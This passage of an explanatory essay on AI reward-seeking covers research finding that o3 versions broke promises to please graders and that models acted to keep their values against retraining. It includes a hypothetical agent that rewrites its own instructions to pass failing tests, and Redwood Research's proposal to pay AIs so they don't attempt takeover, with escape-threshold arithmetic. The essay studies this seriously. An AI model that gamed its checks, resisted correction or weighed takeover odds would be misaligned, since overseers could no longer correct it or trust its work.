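That still falls short of Turner's reward optimizer. The models did what they thought the grader would approve of, which in the promise test meant completing the task, and nobody offered them a high score for doing nothing. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. They tested versions of o3 without safety training, mostly on programming, so the results may not apply to the models people use or to ordinary conversation. Turner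 was right that a wish for reward doesn't follow from how training works, but some training evidently produces something close to it.

### Could a model rewrite its own values?

Experiments have also found that some models act to keep their current values when they learn that training is about to change those values. An agent that judges the change by its present values would behave this way, as the realistic chess program does.

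A language model usually can't edit the numbers that training has set inside it, but much of its behaviour also depends on text. Developers give it instructions, and a model that works as an agent may keep notes between sessions or write training material for its successor. An agent that can edit these texts has something like the chess program's command. Suppose a programming agent keeps failing its tests and adds a line to its instructions: "A program counts as finished when it runs." In the next session it reads the line, writes programs that run but give wrong answers, and marks the job as finished.

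This agent has changed its goal if it now aims only for programs that run. If it still wants to do what the user wants and takes the line as a report of the user's wishes, it has kept its goal and given itself a false belief. Højmark and colleagues' results show how easily an observer could confuse the two. When the researchers changed only what their late version of o3 believed about the grader, it went from breaking most of its promises to keeping most of them, which an observer could mistake for a change of character.

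As with the foxes, we could distinguish the two by giving the agent accurate information. If the user says plainly that programs must give correct answers, an agent with only a false belief should go back to fixing the programs. In either case the repair is easier than retraining a model, since someone only has to find and delete the line.

Developers who try to correct a reward-seeking model face the same problem. If they punish it for lying, it may learn that this grader penalizes lies and keep pursuing the same goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model could pass its safety tests and still behave badly where it predicts that nobody is grading.

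### Paying an AI not to escape

If a model wants something like a high score, its developers could give it one. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers grant an AI whatever it wants that they can easily provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so a sensible society makes sure they can eat without doing so.

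The essay's main example is an AI called Alex that wants a reward of 1 at the end of each task. Its developers promise to calculate a training update with a reward of 1 every time but never use the updated version. Alex doesn't mind, because it wants the reward and doesn't care what happens to the update. In effect, the developers and Alex have agreed on a harmless form of wireheading, where the score no longer measures the work. The deal works only with an AI that values the reward signal itself, so a robot that wanted diamonds in the world would gain nothing from it.

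To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed amount and, say, a 99 percent chance of the cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the amount until the AI was roughly indifferent, then pay that amount for every task on which the AI appeared to cooperate.

Suppose Alex values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If cooperation is worth only 0.2 to it, it has a reason to attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If the developers promise it an outcome worth 0.99 for cooperating, and it fully believes them, that threshold rises to 99 percent. If it thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that they will keep the promise, and expects an outcome worth 0 if they don't, cooperation is worth 0.7 × 0.99, and the threshold falls to about 69 percent.

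A high score alone did little to stop the house robots from escaping when they had almost nothing to lose by it. Under the proposal, an AI does have something to lose, because it forfeits its payments if the developers catch it. That penalty is much less of a deterrent to an AI that is sure it won't be caught, and Redwood Research doesn't expect the proposal to restrain systems far more powerful than people.

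An AI with nothing left to gain may also stop trying, much as the simulated agents with a reset button mostly failed to learn their task. Developers could add a small bonus for good work. For work that nobody can check, such as difficult safety research, Redwood Research suggests that giving no bonus may be better, because the AI would then stop thinking about its grade and be influenced more by other motives, such as wanting to help. Developers could also train an AI that already has its reward to work harder, but it might then get used to the reward and care less about losing it.

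The proposal could backfire if the AI has other, more dangerous aims. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 percent easy to satisfy and 10 percent a desire for power. Once the developers have satisfied the easy ones, little else competes with the desire for power. But an AI whose easily satisfied desires are unmet is open to offers from anyone. If a promise of euphoric images makes a model even slightly more willing to break its rules, a criminal can make that promise as easily as a developer.

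Developers first have to find out what the AI wants. The essay tests a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it either a guaranteed $50 donation to charity or a high chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial the model reluctantly took the donation, and in another it declined to choose. It generally denied having preferences. That may be true, but the denial is weak evidence, because a model that wants good grades has a reason to give whatever answer it thinks will earn them. Højmark and colleagues found this in their tests, where one model reasoned that it should side with users over graders because the graders would reward that.
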